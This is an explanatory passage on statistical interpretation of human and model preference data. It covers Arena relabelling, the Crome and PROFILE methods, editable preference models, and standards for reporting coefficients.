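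An association is enough for this use, because the reward model would learn the same thing whether voters disliked refusals, wanted the harmful content or were testing the chatbot's limits. Someone still has to decide which votes are unwanted. Here the researchers decided, and they call the votes for unsafe responses "misaligned". They looked at pairs with large feature values and confirmed that the refusals were justified. A developer who reversed more votes would have to check again, because pairs with smaller values may include needless refusals that voters were right to reject.

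The same relabelling also changed the ranking of language models. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. On the Elo scale used in chess, a gain of 112 points would raise a model's chance of beating a previously equal opponent from 50% to 66%. The count of 16 depends partly on the zero point used in each fit, but the changes in order do not.

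The new ranking may suit a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils, but only the original describes what Arena's voters preferred. The site's operator makes a similar decision in style-adjusted rankings when it chooses which factors to adjust for.

### Training on rewritten responses

Instead of changing existing votes, a developer can add new pairs. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome, which works in four steps:

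1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine a response's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites a response to be better or worse on one attribute, with as few other changes as possible. The better version counts as the winner.
3. A program puts two responses under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie.
4. The program keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

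The ties discourage the reward model from giving credit for surface features. If the prompt is about tax and both responses are bread recipes, neither is any use, so the longer one should not win. For each tie, training tries to minimise

−½ × [ln P(A wins) + ln P(B wins)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The table shows how accurate BTL reward models built on the language model Gemma-2-9B were on the benchmark RewardBench.

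| Method | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome's lead over RRM comes mostly from safety, and Crome does slightly worse on both kinds of chat. In a version that compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one, Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change that should not affect the choice, such as paraphrasing or stray punctuation.

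Crome needs causal effects because it assumes that only the listed attributes determine quality. Srivastava and colleagues do not test this assumption on people. A language model picks the attributes and rewrites the responses, and nobody votes on the new pairs. "Causal" attributes are therefore the ones a language model selects as relevant to quality. If voters value a friendly tone and the language model does not list it, training on the pairs labeled as ties will make the reward model give it less weight.

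Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, training on such rewrites approximately recovers the true weights of the quality attributes. The proof assumes that improving one of these attributes does not change any surface feature. But they note that making a response clearer can change its length, so the benchmark results are better evidence for Crome than the proof is.

They suggest that Crome's strength comes from the method and not only from the knowledge of the language model that does the rewriting. When they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, Crome still beat RRM by 85% to 83%. But Gemma-3-27B is three times the size of the reward model it helped train, so it may have passed on some of its knowledge.

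### Comparing people with language models

Coefficients can also show where a language model's preferences differ from people's. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, introduce a method for this called PROFILE. It gives each factor a score:

factor score = (pairs where the preferred response has more of the factor − pairs where it has less) ÷ all pairs counted

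Without ties, a score of 0.6 means the response with more of the factor wins 80% of votes. In human votes on summaries of Reddit posts, matching the post's intent scored 0.596, and using words that were not in the post scored −0.167.

Oh and colleagues studied language models as judges and as writers. As judges, the models voted on the same pairs as people. As writers, they produced summaries meant to deserve ratings from 1 to 5, and the researchers assumed that a model preferred whichever summary in a pair had the higher intended rating. In GPT-4o's summaries, length scored 0.978, so the summary it meant to be better was nearly always longer. New words scored 0.472, although people disliked them.

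The researchers then ranked the factors for people and for each language model and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

| Language model | Correlation as writer | Correlation as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.200 | 0.244 |
| Tulu 2.5, smaller reward model | −0.156 | 0.511 |
| Tulu 2.5, larger reward model | 0.111 | 0.644 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.111 | 0.733 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.289 | 0.778 |
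| GPT-4o | 0.156 | 0.822 |

Each correlation compares two rankings of ten factors, which form 45 pairs. As a judge, GPT-4o put 41 of those pairs in the same order as people did. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had the highest agreement with people among the writers, put 29 in the same order. Two unrelated rankings of ten factors typically have a correlation of about 0.25, positive or negative, so the writers' figures are weak evidence of any agreement with people.

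The contrast between judging and writing is probably smaller than it looks, because PROFILE does not control for other factors. In the 100-vote example, length would score 0.36 for people and for any language model that also picked the accurate response 80% of the time, even though length affected neither's choices. People and language-model judges saw the same pairs, so the same confounders affected both rankings. Writers produced their own pairs, in which the factors may be correlated differently. Some of the judges' agreement with people may therefore come from seeing the same pairs rather than having the same preferences.

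Oh and colleagues tried two ways of using the differences. In the first, they told two language-model judges about a factor on which the judges and people disagreed strongly. Agreement with human votes rose from 52.9% to 57.8% for a Tulu model and from 65.1% to 66.4% for Mixtral, or by about ten and three pairs out of the 200 each judged. In the second, GPT-4o compared two summaries and explained its choice, and a language model used this feedback to write a better one. The changes it made correlated with people's ranking of the factors at 0.16 to 0.45, depending on which model wrote the summary. Without the feedback, the correlations were all negative. The published version, *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), reports the same contrast between writing and judging and adds fine-tuning as another way to use it.

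An association is enough to show that a factor deserves a closer look, but a developer who wants to shorten summaries needs evidence of a causal effect, that is, that people would prefer the shorter versions. PROFILE treats people's votes as the standard, so it counts any departure from them as a fault, even one a developer might want, such as a judge penalising errors that voters miss.

### Editing a preference model in words

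People can also correct the coefficients themselves. In two experiments in *From Weights to Words*, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, making 20 choices each. A language model had already named ten dimensions for each kind of choice, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films, and a BTL model estimated each person's coefficients on them.

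After each choice, some participants saw what the model had inferred, for instance that they liked emotional films. One group could confirm or remove each inference. Another could move it along a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". The program then chose the coefficients that minimised

−log-likelihood of the choices + (λ/2) × sum of squared coefficients + (μ/2) × sum of squared gaps between the coefficients and the edits

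A larger μ gives the edits more weight. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on choices left out of the fit.

| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirm-or-remove edits added | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Five-point edits added | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Predictions did not improve when people confirmed or removed inferences about films. Yet these people preferred the summary that used their edits and rated its prediction as more accurate, so their approval is poor evidence that the coefficients are right. For the dilemmas, the gains come from values of μ that the researchers chose after the experiment using other participants' data, because the value used during the experiment gave the edits too much weight.

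Predicting a person's choices requires only an association between properties and choices. But her edits to the inferred preferences can supply information that the choices lack. If she picks a film that is both emotional and historical, the choice doesn't show which property she liked, but she can say which it was. She also decides which inferences are wrong, although only for dimensions that the language model has named.

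For chatbot responses, the paper tested the dimensions without participants. Fifteen dimensions captured 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. We don't yet know whether editing would work as well for chatbots.

Movva and colleagues leave more of the decision to developers. They chose to fit individual coefficients for paragraphs and lists because personalising formatting posed little risk, whereas personalising political content could create echo chambers.

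### What to report

Readers need the following information to judge a coefficient. The researcher should:

1. Describe the voters, the prompts and the source of the responses, and say which votes she left out. Movva and colleagues kept only Reddit pairs in which the winner had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the loser. Keeping only clear results can make coefficients larger. Suppose a factor adds 0.5 to the log-odds and three people vote independently on each pair. If the analyst keeps only unanimous pairs, the coefficient becomes 1.5, and the win rate rises from 62% to 82%.
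2. Define each factor and report how often the labels match careful human labels. A clear definition is not enough. Three outside researchers found all 47 of the features they checked for Movva and colleagues easy to interpret, but the average correlation between the descriptions and the features was only 0.33.
3. State the unit and convert the coefficient into a win rate. It is easy to make mistakes here. Movva and colleagues write that one standard deviation of a feature multiplies the log-odds by the exponential of the coefficient, but it multiplies the odds. In an even contest the log-odds are zero, so multiplying them would change nothing.
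4. List the controls and give the reason for each. A researcher may include length because she thinks it is a confounder, or because she has decided that it should not count. Readers should know which.
5. Give intervals that allow for several votes by the same person. If each person votes 50 times and her votes have a correlation of 0.05 in how they bear on the factor, the correct interval is nearly twice as wide as one that treats the votes as independent.
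6. Say how many factors she tried. If none of 32 independent factors matters, there is still an 81% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test. Dividing 5% by 32 gives a stricter threshold of 0.16%, which keeps the chance of any false result below 5%.
7. Show the results with and without the controls, since adding one can shrink a coefficient as much as length did for lists on Arena.
8. Test predictions on votes left out of the fit, ideally from new voters, and compare them with a reward model's. The comparison shows how much of what predicts votes is missing from the coefficients, which for Movva and colleagues' features was little on Arena but most of it on HH-RLHF.

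### Rewriting "people prefer lists"

The sentence "people prefer lists" leaves out who voted and what the lists competed against. It also suggests that the list caused the votes and that nearly everyone agrees. The right correction depends on the evidence. The table uses both Movva and colleagues' results for Community Alignment and the edited pairs that Zhang and colleagues showed to automatic judges.

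| Evidence | Accurate sentence |
|---|---|
| Observed votes | In Community Alignment, responses with lists won about 74% of votes against equally long responses in paragraphs, though other differences may explain part of this. |
| Edited responses | When researchers removed the lists from 200 responses, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the list 76% of the time, counting ties as half. |
| Individual voters | Most Community Alignment voters favour lists, but an estimated 18% favour paragraphs. |

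The 74% comes from a win-rate change of −48 points for paragraphs, which means that paragraphs would get 26% of the votes and lists 74% in an otherwise even contest. In the sentence about edited responses, a writer can attribute the choices to the list but cannot mention people, because no people voted on those pairs.
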